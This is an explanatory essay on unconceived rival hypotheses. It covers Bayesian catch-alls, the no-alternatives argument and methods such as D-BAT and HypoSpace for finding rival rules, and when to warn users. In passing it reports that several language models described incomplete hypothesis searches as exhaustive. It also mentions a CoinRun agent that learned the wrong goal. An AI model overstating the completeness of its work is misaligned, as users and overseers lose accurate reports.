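A system can include a catch-all hypothesis for the possibilities it hasn't represented, but the catch-all doesn't provide the likelihood that Bayes' theorem needs. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* illustrates this with the movement of the earth. Some astronomical hypotheses, together with suitable background assumptions, imply that nearby stars should appear to shift against distant ones during the year. The denial of such a hypothesis doesn't by itself imply whether the stars should appear to shift, because only some of the ways the denial could be true would produce a shift.

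Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, trace the use of a catch-all hypothesis to Abner Shimony, who suggested in 1970 that it should have no numerical prior. In 1992 John Earman described it as a source of probability for theories nobody has thought of yet. A new theory is "shaved off" the catch-all and takes some of its credence, while the older theories keep theirs.

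Earman wasn't satisfied with shaving off, partly because later theories would start with smaller and smaller credences. If the catch-all begins with 0.1 and each new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth theory gets only about 0.0001. He also thought that the method doesn't describe scientific revolutions, in which a radically new theory changes the whole range of possibilities.

Wenmackers and Romeijn follow Shimony in refusing to give the catch-all a number, but they keep it in the calculation. Let τ be its prior and x its likelihood, both unknown. If P(H) is the prior that a listed hypothesis H would have without a catch-all, its posterior is

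(1 − τ) P(H) P(E | H) / [(1 − τ) Σ P(Hⱼ) P(E | Hⱼ) + τx]

where the sum runs over all the listed hypotheses. Nobody can work out this number without τ and x. But both disappear when we divide the posterior of one listed hypothesis by that of another, because the denominators are the same and 1 − τ cancels. A learner can therefore calculate that "coin" is four times as probable as "end" without knowing how probable either is.

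The two philosophers call this approach "vocal", and also describe a "silent" one that omits the symbols and makes every credence conditional on the truth being on the list. They recommend the silent approach in normal times and the vocal one when a new hypothesis arrives. Because τ has no fixed value, later theories don't have to start with tiny credences. The drawback, which they accept, is that the learner has no definite unconditional credence in any theory. This seems acceptable for a system that reports to users. The system can support the claim "If one of these two rules is right, the probability that it is 'coin' is 0.8", which would be much stronger without the first clause.

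### Five positive dishes

Wenmackers and Romeijn use a story about a food inspector to explain how a new hypothesis enters the calculation. The inspector wants to know whether a restaurant takes the required precautions against Salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection if the restaurant takes them and a 20 percent chance if it does not. She orders five dishes, and her test strips are positive for all five.

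If the kitchen takes precautions, the probability of this result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. Starting from equal priors, the inspector should now be more than 99.9999 percent sure that the kitchen is careless. But even a careless kitchen would produce five infected dishes only about once in 3,000 visits. She begins to wonder whether the strips were contaminated, in which case they would turn positive whatever was in the food.

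Wenmackers and Romeijn give all three hypotheses equal priors, which makes contaminated strips 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen after the five results. A much smaller prior leads to nearly the same conclusion. Suppose she gives contaminated strips only 1 percent and splits the rest evenly, with 49.5 percent each for a careful and a careless kitchen. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives

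- contaminated strips: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01
- careless kitchen: 0.495 × 0.00032 = 0.00016
- careful kitchen: 0.495 × 0.0000000001, which is negligible

The posterior probability that the strips are contaminated is 0.01 / 0.01016, or about 98 percent. Her credence that the kitchen is careless and the strips work falls from near certainty to less than 2 percent, even though she has tested no more food.

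She could not have got this answer from a catch-all with the same 1 percent prior, because she has no reason to choose any particular likelihood for "something else" until she has a specific idea of what it is. Its posterior depends on that choice. If "something else" makes five positives certain, its posterior is also 98 percent. If it makes each strip positive half the time at random, the likelihood is 1/32 and the posterior is about 66 percent. If it makes positive results impossible, the posterior is 0.

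Letting old evidence count fully for new hypotheses is also risky, because people can invent hypotheses to fit it. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that a learner using Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule can lose the usual Bayesian guarantee that its predictions will eventually be right if it comes to consider the true hypothesis. This can happen when the learner never stops adding false hypotheses, each fitted to the data so far. The paper's remedy is to give a new hypothesis no credit for evidence that came before it. The inspector's credence in contaminated strips would then be only 1 percent after the first five dishes, and she would need about five more positive results to reach 97 percent. This seems too strict for her, since contaminated strips are a familiar problem that she didn't make up to fit the results. It is more reasonable for a system that can produce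 thousands of candidate rules a minute.

### When nothing is surprising

The inspector looked for another hypothesis because the results were very improbable under both of the ones she had. A low probability isn't enough by itself, since any particular sequence of 100 fair coin flips is extremely improbable. Wenmackers and Romeijn add that some other result should have been much more probable, as a mostly negative set of strips would have been here. They leave the decision to look for a new hypothesis outside their theory.

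Once the inspector has thought of contaminated strips, the five positives no longer surprise her. But suppose the kitchen had put the same infected sauce on all five dishes. That would also make five positives practically certain, and would break her assumption that the dishes were independent. If she gave the sauce a prior of 1 percent too, each explanation would have a posterior probability of about 50 percent. If the sauce never occurs to her, she will report a 98 percent probability that the strips are contaminated, and she won't be able to tell from the five results that she has missed anything.

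The CoinRun agent was in this position from the start. A learner that represented only "reach the end" would have predicted the reward perfectly on all 100,000 training levels, so a monitor that searches for new hypotheses when the data fit badly would never have triggered. Such a monitor is still worth having because it catches cases like the five dishes. But a system whose monitor has never triggered has no evidence against rival hypotheses that fit the data equally well.

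A faulty test can even produce reassuring results. Suppose the inspector's strips never turn positive and she tests 20 dishes. A careful kitchen has an 82 percent chance of producing 20 negatives, so she would see nothing odd and become about 99 percent sure that the kitchen was careful. To find the fault, she would have to try a strip on something she knew was infected, which her ordinary work doesn't supply. Similarly, the agent would have to encounter a moved coin.

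### Learning to draw a distinction

Many philosophers think that Bayesians must change their theory to account for people becoming aware of new possibilities, because the standard theory would need a catch-all hypothesis, which these philosophers consider defective. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) disagrees. She argues that becoming aware of a proposition means becoming able to distinguish more finely between possibilities, and that the standard theory handles this well.

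In the inspector's case, "the kitchen is careless" always covered two situations that she had not told apart, one with working strips and one with contaminated strips. So did "the kitchen is careful". If contamination has a probability of 1 percent in either kind of kitchen, the five positives leave her only about 51 percent sure that the kitchen is careless, though she was almost certain before she considered contamination.

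The odds between "careless" and "careful" have fallen from 3.2 million to 1 to roughly even. This is consistent with Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule, which preserves the ratio between two narrower hypotheses, careless with working strips and careful with working strips. But it shows that whether a ratio should stay fixed depends on how the hypotheses are described. Reverse Bayesianism is the rule that the ratios between old credences should stay fixed when someone becomes aware of new possibilities. Applied to "careless" and "careful", it would keep the odds at 3.2 million to 1, even though the strips had never really tested the kitchen. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that the general version endorsed by the philosopher Richard Bradley gives wrong results, and that no plausible restriction would repair it.

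De Canson's view also suggests that a system can report something true without representing the missing rival. An agent that can't see coins might still have good evidence that "moving right earns the reward on levels like these". That claim is true on the training levels whether the coin rule or the end rule is right. The agent goes wrong only if it extends the claim to other kinds of levels. Its developers may have to specify where the claim applies, because an agent that can't see coins can't see that a level with a moved coin is different.

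### Searching and finding nothing

Scientists sometimes defend a theory by pointing out that nobody has found an alternative despite years of trying. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) examines when this is a good argument. If few alternatives exist, a search for them is more likely to fail, and the theory is also more likely to be right. A failed search can therefore support the theory by making it more likely that few alternatives exist, even though it produces no new data about the theory's subject.

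A failed search for alternatives to a hypothesis is stronger evidence that none exist when the searcher was more likely to find one. Suppose we start with a credence of 0.5 that no serious alternative exists. If the search would find an existing alternative 80 percent of the time, its failure raises that credence to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83 percent. If it would succeed only 5 percent of the time, the credence rises to just 51 percent. If the searcher can't represent the alternatives at all, the credence stays at 50 percent however long the search lasts, so a system can't treat its failure to think of a rival as evidence about rivals outside its hypothesis space.

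Often we don't know how good the searcher is. If we think success rates of 80 and 5 percent are equally likely, a failed search raises our credence that no alternative exists from 50 to about 63 percent. It also raises our credence that the searcher has the lower success rate from 50 to 62 percent. Telling these explanations apart would require testing the searcher on problems where alternatives are known to exist.

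The starting credence also matters. If it is 0.01 instead of 0.5, even the good search raises it only to about 0.05. Tushar Menon objects that the argument is significant only with implausible priors for the number of alternatives. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the priors it needs are plausible in a successful field of research. Menon's objection is harder to answer for a new machine learning task, which has no such history of success.

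Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, points out that the argument's proof assumes the number of alternatives to be independent of how complex the problem is, and proves a more general version. Van Basshuysen (2015) objects that the argument won't convince an empiricist who doesn't already accept that something other than empirical data can confirm a theory. That objection matters less here, because someone who only wants to know whether a list of hypotheses is complete can treat the search for alternatives as an ordinary experiment on the list.

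### Doubt in a criminal trial

Courts face the same problem, because nobody at a trial can imagine every sequence of events that might have led to the evidence. If the mere possibility of an unimagined innocent explanation counted as reasonable doubt, no court could convict anyone. In *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, the legal scholar Jellema proposes that judges and jurors may presume they have considered every plausible scenario unless they have good reason to believe otherwise. Under this proposal, they should acquit if their evidence supports the belief that they have missed plausible scenarios in which the defendant is innocent, even if they can't describe one.

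Suppose the police settled on a suspect within an hour and never asked who else had a key to the building. A juror can then have good reason to think a serious alternative is missing without being able to name another suspect. Jellema (2023), in *Reasonable Doubt, Robust Evidential Probability and the Unknown*, calls this kind of information higher-order evidence, and adds that it also matters whether the scenarios being considered are detailed enough. A gap is easier to miss in a vague story than in an hour-by-hour account.

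*Reasonable Doubt and Alternative Hypotheses* (Hahn and Hartmann, 2020) studies how learning about other possibilities can change a person's belief in a suspect's guilt, without any new evidence linking those possibilities to the crime. The food inspector's belief changed in the same way when she thought of the strips.

Jellema's standard is a good way to tell a useful warning from a routine disclaimer. A system that adds "I may have missed something" to every answer is like a juror who could never convict because some doubt is always possible. A system should give the warning when there is a specific reason to think its list of hypotheses is incomplete, such as data that all come from one hospital. But presuming the list is complete is safer in court, where a defence lawyer is paid to look for innocent explanations, than in ordinary training, where nobody is assigned to look for alternatives.

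### How large should the catch-all be?

A poor fit with all the listed hypotheses, a record of misses on similar tasks, a careless search, or the recent discovery of a hypothesis everyone had overlooked can each justify giving the catch-all a credence above zero. If new theories take their credence from the catch-all, as Earman described, each discovery makes it smaller. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* points out that a discovery might instead be a reason to make it larger, because it shows that the old list was incomplete. For example, the inspector who has just thought of contaminated strips has more reason than before to wonder whether she has missed other explanations.

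The paper also calculates what follows if there is probably at least one missing theory as plausible as the best available one. The catch-all should then have at least as much credence as the best theory. Even after evidence has eliminated every other listed theory, the credence in the best one is

P(best) / [P(best) + P(catch-all)]

which can't exceed about 1/2. With two equally plausible missing theories, by the same reasoning, the limit would be 1/3, and with nine it would be 1/10. Somebody would have to count theories that nobody has formulated, and the answer would change with how finely they divided them. This is the old trouble with the principle of indifference in a worse form, because here there isn't even a list to argue about.

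Good evidence about the size of the catch-all may take a long time to arrive. The paper compares scientists to masons who begin a cathedral knowing they won't see it finished. If a theory stays stable for generations while people try hard to replace it, their successors may have good reason to think few rivals remain. Evidentialists hold that until then, nobody should go beyond the present evidence. The paper tentatively defends voluntarism, which permits a range of credences in the catch-all, partly because some scientists may do better work if they believe their theories. That reason has little force for a system that answers questions, because its users gain nothing from its optimism.

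A system's miss rate on similar tasks is the most defensible basis for estimating the probability that the true rule is missing from its list. Suppose a system has settled on "reach the end", and its record justifies a credence of 0.15 that the true rule is missing. On a level with a moved coin, the missing rule might or might not reward an agent for reaching the end, so the probability that reaching the end earns the reward is between 0.85 and 1. The reliability of the lower figure depends on how similar the tasks in the record are to this game, and a different choice of tasks might have given 0.7 or 0.95. A user also can't tell from the range that the coin's position needs testing.

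## Can a system be made to search for rivals it has missed?

Training more networks in the usual way often won't reveal the rivals a system has missed, because the new networks tend to share its preference for simple rules. Engineers have tried training a second model to differ from the first, and researchers have tested whether language models can list alternatives when asked. Both approaches find rivals that ordinary training misses. It is harder to tell how many they still miss, and therefore how much a search that finds nothing should reassure us.

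### Training a second model to disagree

The best-known method is D-BAT, short for "Diversity-By-disAgreement Training", which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed for networks that sort inputs into classes. It needs labelled training data and a second set of inputs without labels, preferably of kinds that the training data leave out. An engineer trains the first model in the ordinary way, then trains a second one to minimise

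error on the labelled data + α × agreement with the first model on the unlabelled inputs

where α sets how much the agreement counts. Suppose there are two possible answers, 0 and 1, and the models give answer 1 the probabilities p₁ and p₂. If each model drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, the answers would differ with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂. The agreement term is minus the logarithm of that number. If both models give answer 1 a probability of 0.9, their answers would differ 18 percent of the time and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model lowers its probability to 0.1, the figure rises to 82 percent and the penalty falls to 0.20. The second model therefore gains by reversing the first one's answers on the unlabelled inputs, while the labels stop it from doing the same on the training data.

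Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this produces the right rival in a very small example. Suppose every training object is either a red circle labelled 1 or a blue square labelled 0, and the first model has learned to classify by colour. The unlabelled objects are red squares and blue circles. The first model predicts 1 for red squares and 0 for blue circles, so the second has to predict 0 for red squares and 1 for blue circles. Combined with the training labels, these predictions give the rule "circles are 1 and squares are 0".

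The researchers also used pictures that paired a digit with a vehicle, like those of Shah and colleagues. In the test pictures the digit was random and only the vehicle gave the right answer. An ordinary model scored 50.0 percent, which is chance. D-BAT scored 73.3 percent when its unlabelled pictures came from the same source as the test pictures, and 58.0 percent when they showed digits above other things, such as frogs and cats. Both scores are for the better of D-BAT's two models, which the researchers picked using labelled pictures with random digits. They needed these new labels because the search supplied a rival rule but could not determine which rule was right.

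D-BAT also helped with a more practical task, recognising tumours in tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Accuracy rose from 80.3 to 93.1 percent when the method used unlabelled images from that hospital, and to 88.8 percent when the images came from a different one. On photographs of household objects, a single D-BAT model did no better than an ordinary one, within the margin of error.

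### Two other ways to make models differ

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) proposed an earlier method that needs no unlabelled inputs. It compares the models' input gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. In a simplified case with two features, a model that uses only the digit has the gradient (1, 0), and one that uses only the vehicle has (0, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 0 for this pair and 1 for two models that both use the digit. Training penalises high values of this sum at every training example, so the models have to fit the same labels while responding to different parts of the picture.

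Teney and colleagues tested this on pictures made of four blocks, each enough on its own to predict the label. With ordinary training, all 32 models relied on the handwritten digit and did no better than chance when only one of the other blocks was informative. With the penalty, the best of 32 models for each block scored 96 percent on digits, 82 on house numbers, 69 on clothing and 61 on small photographs. Models trained on pictures in which only the tested block was informative scored 100, 90, 77 and 69 percent, so the search found all four rules, though the models learned some of them imperfectly.

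But different gradients do not guarantee different rules. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that two networks can have unrelated gradients and still use the same information. When they tried the method with only two models, it did not find a good second rule. Teney and colleagues' models can also share the part of the network that extracts features from the picture, and if that part discards a feature, none of the models can use it.

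*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, a method that trains several output layers, or "heads", on top of one network. DivDis penalises the mutual information between the heads' predictions, which is how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. Simply rewarding opposite answers wouldn't be enough, because a head that reverses another head's answer on every unlabelled input may be using exactly the same features and so reveal nothing new.

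Pagliardini and colleagues object that this is the wrong measure. In the coloured-shapes example, if the unlabelled set contains only red squares and blue circles, the colour rule and the shape rule always give opposite answers. Knowing one answer then reveals the other, so DivDis would penalise this pair of rules as heavily as possible. In an even mixture of all four kinds of object, the rules agree half the time, their mutual information is zero, and DivDis favours the pair. Lee and colleagues' toy problem had such a mixture, while Pagliardini and colleagues tested DivDis only on the combinations missing from the training data. D-BAT has difficulty with a mixture because it pushes the second model to contradict the first even on red circles and blue squares, where both should match the training labels. The better measure therefore depends on which unlabelled inputs are available.

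After training the heads, DivDis uses labels for the inputs where they differ most to choose the best head. In one test, the training photographs showed waterbirds only over water and landbirds only over land. With 16 new labels, DivDis scored 82.4 percent on its worst combination of bird and background. An ordinary pair of networks scored 34.8 percent, and using labels to choose between them raised that only to 36.0 percent because the pair didn't include a good rival.

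### Useless rivals and worse predictions

An engineer would need pictures of CoinRun levels with moved coins to find "reach the coin" with D-BAT or DivDis. Anyone who thought to supply them would already have mostly imagined the rival. This need for foresight matters less for a system in use, because unfamiliar inputs arrive whether or not anyone has thought of them. For example, a hospital that buys a new scanner could use the scanner's first unlabelled images to look for models that fit the old data but disagree about the new. But this can't warn anyone about an input that hasn't appeared yet.

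Forced disagreement can also produce a rival not worth taking seriously. A large network may learn to recognise the unlabelled pictures as unfamiliar and follow the rule "go by the digit in familiar pictures and give the opposite answer in the others". This rule fits the training data and disagrees with the first model on the unlabelled pictures, as the engineer asked, but it has the same form as "grue". Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails this way when it is easier to tell the two sets of inputs apart than to learn a new feature. They also warn that if the first model is right about the unlabelled inputs, too strong a penalty may force the second to make mistakes. The best value of α in their experiments ranged from one millionth to 1, so getting a useful rival takes some tuning.

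In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested how training an ensemble's networks to disagree affects their average prediction. Encouraging disagreement improved 73 percent of 86 ensembles of small networks, but it worsened 61 percent of 134 ensembles of large networks and made no significant difference to another 29 percent. On ImageNet, the strongest setting lowered accuracy from 71.5 to 70.2 percent. Large networks are usually confident and right on ordinary inputs. If four networks all give the correct answer a probability close to 1, they can disagree only if at least one of them becomes less accurate.

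Abe and colleagues' result is not a direct test of D-BAT, because they encouraged disagreement on the training data and D-BAT encourages it on separate inputs. The result is still a good reason to keep the search for rivals separate from prediction. An engineer can keep using the original model for ordinary inputs and use the second only to find cases where the answer is in doubt.

Later work has tried to remove some of these limits. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) extends D-BAT so that it needs no separate set of unlabelled inputs. *DIVE* (2024) also needs no such set. It applies to networks of connected points and trains models to disagree about which part of the network matters. Training can't directly maximise the number of answers on which models differ, so engineers use a smoother stand-in. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy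 Surrogates* (2025) shows that common stand-ins are inconsistent, which means that even optimising them perfectly may not produce the most disagreement. It offers a replacement that could also be used in methods like D-BAT. A search may therefore find few rivals because of the stand-in it uses, even when many exist.

### Asking language models for every answer

These methods produce networks, and somebody then has to work out what rule each one follows. A language model can state its hypotheses in words or symbols, which makes them much easier to report. Researchers can count the hypotheses it leaves out only on tasks where they know the full list. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces three such tasks.

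In the causal task, a model is told which variables change when an experimenter disturbs each one, and must propose diagrams of what causes what. Suppose that disturbing A changes B and C, disturbing B changes only C, and disturbing C changes nothing else. A may affect C only through B, or it may also affect C directly. Two diagrams fit, so a complete answer includes both. In the second task, the model is given the top view of a stack of blocks and must propose possible heights for each column. If three columns are occupied, with one to three blocks in each, there are 3³ = 27 answers. In the third, it proposes logical rules, such as "x and not y", that connect two yes-or-no traits of the parents to a trait of the offspring.

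A program checks every proposal and calculates three scores. Validity is the share of proposals that fit the observations. Uniqueness is the share that do not repeat an earlier proposal. Recovery is the number of different valid hypotheses found, divided by the number that exist. Suppose there are ten valid hypotheses and a model makes ten proposals. Nine are valid but include only four different hypotheses, and the tenth is wrong and unlike the others. Validity is then 90 percent, uniqueness 50 percent and recovery 40 percent. A test that checked only whether each answer was correct would not reveal that the model had missed six of the ten valid hypotheses.

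In most experiments the number of proposals equalled the number of valid hypotheses, so a model could afford no repeats or mistakes. The three strongest models achieved the following average recovery:

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams, six variables | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Causal diagrams, 160 answers | 71.2% | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Blocks, 27 answers | 98.8% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
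| Blocks, 125 answers | 75.2% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| Logical rules, hardest level | 48.0% | 47.4% | 36.5% |

On the causal task with 160 answers, every proposal from all three models was valid, but about 46 of GPT-5's 160 proposals were repeats. Weaker models had trouble much earlier. With six variables, Claude Opus 4 recovered 51 percent of the diagrams and GPT-4o recovered 7 percent. In a case based on real experiments with six yeast genes, GPT-5 and Grok 4 found every hypothesis that fitted, while Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 found none.

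### Why more samples may not help

Chen and colleagues explain low recovery with a formula. Let M be the number of valid hypotheses, and suppose a model proposes hypothesis h with probability p(h) each time, whatever it has proposed before. The chance of missing h in all of N attempts is (1 − p(h))ᴺ, so the expected recovery is

(1/M) Σ [1 − (1 − p(h))ᴺ]

where the sum runs over the valid hypotheses. For example, let 16 out of 160 hypotheses share 99 percent of the probability equally, and let the other 144 share the remaining 1 percent. After 160 attempts, the model will almost certainly have found the 16 favourites, but on average it will have found fewer than two of the others, for a recovery of 11 percent. Three times as many attempts would raise that only to 13 percent. A user would need about 10,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing any particular one of the 144, and no number of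 attempts would reveal a hypothesis with probability 0.

This explains how a model can always be right and still miss most of the possibilities, but it doesn't fully explain the results on the causal task. Even if a model favoured no hypothesis over another, 160 independent attempts would recover only about 63 percent of 160 hypotheses, which is close to what the three models achieved. Their near-perfect scores on smaller sets, however, would be practically impossible with independent attempts. The setup shows a model its earlier proposals, and the strongest models evidently used them to avoid repeats when the list was short. With 160 answers, they seem to have stopped doing this reliably. This is comparatively easy to correct, because an ordinary program can keep the list and reject duplicates.

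The bias toward simple hypotheses is a deeper problem. At the hardest level of the logical task, GPT-5 recovered 68 percent of the rules with up to three operators (such as "and", "or" and "not"), but none of the seven models recovered any rules with four or five. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, had little consistent effect. Gemini's recovery stayed between 46 and 50 percent across the temperatures tested. With three times as many samples, Claude Opus 4's recovery rose by about 2 points, while Gemini's fell by 10.

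Chen and colleagues then told the models how complex each proposal should be, working up from the simplest level. This raised overall recovery for four of the seven models and lowered it for the other three. Grok 4 went from finding none of the complex rules to finding 17 percent of them, but DeepSeek-R1's overall recovery fell from 26 to 6 percent. GPT-5 found 3 percent of the complex rules, but this gain was smaller than its loss on the simple ones. The researchers also set the number of attempts at each level based on how many valid answers that level contained, which a user with a real problem wouldn't know.

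However, some of the missing rules would make no difference to a user. The benchmark treats "x and y" and "y and x" as the same rule, but it counts "x" and "x or (x and y)" as different, although they always give the same answer. In one example, a single observation left 40 valid expressions. The two traits have only four combinations, and the observation fixed the answer for one of them, so the 40 expressions can make at most 2³ = 8 different sets of predictions. A biologist might care which expression describes the mechanism, but someone who only wanted predictions would need at most eight rivals. Low recovery on this task therefore doesn't show how many practically important rivals a model missed.

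The models' reasons for stopping are more worrying. In the same example, GPT-4o gave 9 of the 40 expressions and described its search as exhaustive. Grok 4 stopped at 22 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 23, treating those as sufficient. Users should not take a model's claim that its search was complete as evidence that it was.

### Evidence from newer models

HypoSpace tested models from 2024 and 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. More recent studies test somewhat different abilities, but they suggest that newer models' searches are also incomplete.

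*Searching for What Matters* (2026) gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 large tables of data and asked what affected an outcome. The researchers had generated the data, hiding 351 effects across 15 tasks. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, found 39 percent of them, and an agent designed for the task found 51 percent. After each discovery, the specialised agent subtracts what the discovery explains and searches what is left. Without that step, it produced 69 percent more duplicates and found 12 percentage points fewer effects. In about 69 percent of the misses, the agent had identified a relevant variable but got the form or size of its effect wrong. The hidden effects were all true together, so they were not rivals. Subtraction would not directly help an agent find a rival that explains the same data equally well, because subtracting what one hypothesis explains would leave nothing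 for the other to explain.

Models also seem slow to consider a richer rule when a simple one starts to fail. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) gave 14 language models examples that broke a simple rule but fit a richer one. After three such examples, the models scored between 0.09 and 0.43 on a scale of how far their predictions moved. A Bayesian learner that gave the richer rule a prior of just 0.005 would have scored above 0.80. The models also changed their predictions for inputs that the richer rule did not cover, so they were reacting to the exceptions without learning the pattern behind them. When hypotheses are tied, the training data contain no such exceptions.

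Checking a hypothesis is often easier than thinking of it. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked language models either to judge whether items belonged to a set or to list all its members. Judging scores rose from 0.60 for the smallest model in the main series to 0.77 for the largest, and listing scores rose from 0.26 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect. Asking a model to review the finished list does little to fix this, because models detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

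The same models had almost perfect scores, about 0.99, when they could write the membership rule as a short program instead of listing the members. Letting GPT-5.1 reason before answering also closed nearly the whole gap between judging and listing on a task with such a rule. This suggests that when a program can generate every candidate and test it against the observations, as in HypoSpace's problems, a language model could do better by writing that program than by trying to recall the answers one at a time. This works only when somebody can specify the full range of candidates, and the program will not find anything outside it.

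### What a search establishes

People have to work out what a rival found by a search is before they can judge whether it is serious. In the test with digits and vehicles, Lee and colleagues made heat maps of the parts of a picture that affected each head, and found that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. A person can then describe the rival as "go by the vehicle" and judge whether it is serious. If the rival is serious, it doesn't matter how poor the search was or how many other rivals it missed.

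By the no-alternatives argument, a search that finds nothing should be stronger evidence that there is no rival when the searcher has a higher success rate. But a single rate can mislead, because a search may be good at finding one kind of rival and useless for another. Suppose we start with a credence of 40 percent that there is no serious rival, 30 percent that there is a simple one and 30 percent that there is a complex one. Suppose also that the search has GPT-5's success rates on the hardest logical rules, which were 68 percent for simple rivals and zero for complex ones. An empty search then raises the credence that there is no rival to only about 50 percent. It lowers the credence in a simple rival to 12 percent and raises the credence in a complex one to 38 percent. To interpret an empty search, engineers therefore need to test the searcher on known rivals of each kind they are worried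 about.

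## When is reporting the ambiguity worth its cost, and what should the report say?

Telling the user about a serious rival hypothesis takes time and attention. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how probable the rival is, how much damage a wrong guess would do, and how easily someone can find out which hypothesis is true.

### A dose for a child

Suppose a system has learned from trials in adults that two tablets is the right dose, and now has to recommend a dose for a child. It favours the hypothesis that children need the same dose as adults, and gives a credence of p to the rival hypothesis that two tablets is too many. Recommending two tablets gains 10 points if the favoured hypothesis is true and loses 100 if the rival is. Asking a paediatrician first costs 1 point and avoids the loss, because the paediatrician will stop a wrong dose. The expected values are

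- recommending at once: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p
- asking first: 10(1 − p) − 1 = 9 − 10p

Asking is better by 100p − 1 points, so it pays once p exceeds 1 percent. At 2 percent, for example, recommending at once is worth 7.8 points and asking first is worth 8.8. (Above 90 percent, the best choice is to recommend nothing and not bother asking.)

A system that gives the rival a credence of 0 never asks, because it expects asking to lose 1 point and prevent no losses. Raising the loss from 100 points to a million wouldn't change this. Suppose the rival is true for 5 drugs out of every 100. Always recommending at once scores 95 × 10 − 5 × 100 = 450 points, while always asking first scores 950 − 100 = 850. The system can't discover this from its own credences, so someone else has to make it ask. Its developers could, for example, require it to consult a paediatrician whenever a patient is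 younger than anyone in the trials.

### The general rule

Let acting be worth G if the favoured hypothesis is true and −L if the rival is, and let asking cost c. Acting at once is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, and asking first is worth (1 − p)G − c. The gain G cancels when we compare them, so asking is better than acting at once when

p > c / L

If the person asked would catch the mistake only with probability d, the threshold rises to c / (dL). For example, if a paediatrician misses half of all wrong doses, the threshold would rise from 1 to 2 percent.

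The system often doesn't need an exact credence to apply this rule. Suppose the evidence supports only a range for p, from 0.5 to 20 percent. If p is 0.5 percent, asking is worse than not asking by half a point on average, but if p is 20 percent, asking is better by 19 points. Most people would ask without trying to narrow the range.

The rule assumes that the two hypotheses call for different actions. In general, the value of finding out which is true is

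[(1 − p) × best payoff if the favoured hypothesis is true + p × best payoff if the rival is true] − best expected payoff without finding out

Suppose a patient has one of two infections, and the same antibiotic is the best treatment for both. It is worth 10 points against one and 6 against the other. The doctor will prescribe it whatever a test shows, so the two parts of the formula are equal and the test is worth nothing. The system doesn't need to report the ambiguity for that decision, even if it can't distinguish the infections at all. An official tracking an outbreak might still want to know which infection the patient has, and a system without information about its readers can't always determine whether the difference matters.

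### Too many warnings

The threshold rule doesn't exclude contrived rivals, because anyone can attach an enormous loss to one. If the rival is that two tablets will become deadly in 2030, with a loss of a billion points, the threshold falls to one in a billion. The system should therefore check whether a rival is serious before it considers the stakes, and set this one aside for the same reason it sets aside "reach the coin until 2030".

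Unnecessary questions can also make later, important ones less useful, because people learn to ignore warnings. If a system asks about rivals just above the 1 percent threshold, about 99 of every 100 questions will be unnecessary. A user who notices this may start clicking "yes" without reading. If that happens nine times in ten, asking prevents only a tenth of the losses, and the threshold rises to 10 percent.

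A system needn't repeat a warning with every answer. The dosing hypotheses are indistinguishable because of the training data, so developers can state the limitation once, when doctors are choosing the software: "We trained this system on adults only." The system can then repeat the warning only when the patient is a child. This works if the system or its developers can recognise the inputs for which the hypotheses give different answers.

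Caution can also make a system much less useful. *ThinkJev* (2026) measured this for a fast mode of several language models, using a statistical test to choose how confident a model had to be before it could answer, given a limit on its error rate. With a limit of 5 percent, the fast mode of Qwen3.5-27B could answer only 24.5 percent of the questions, and it got 3.9 percent of those wrong. With a limit of 1 percent, it could answer none, partly because there was too little test data. Even a model that made no mistakes would have needed about 300 independent groups of answers to pass at the 1 percent limit, since a model with an error rate of 1 percent would get 300 in a row right about 5 percent of the time.

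A system that is in doubt can also try to resolve its uncertainty instead of withholding an answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, argue that most work on uncertainty in language models aims only to decide whether to accept or reject an answer. They want systems to ask the user, look something up or run an experiment. In the dosing example, a system that refused to recommend a dose would lose 10 points whenever the usual dose was right, while one that asked would lose 1. The objection about usefulness is therefore strong against refusing, but much weaker against asking a question that loses few points.

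### Stakes, and who should set the threshold

If a mistake loses 100 points, a 2 percent credence in the rival is a good reason to ask. If a mistake loses only 10, the threshold for asking is 10 percent and the system should go ahead, although the evidence is the same. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk". Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements because of this risk. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want better evidence that a drug contains no lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

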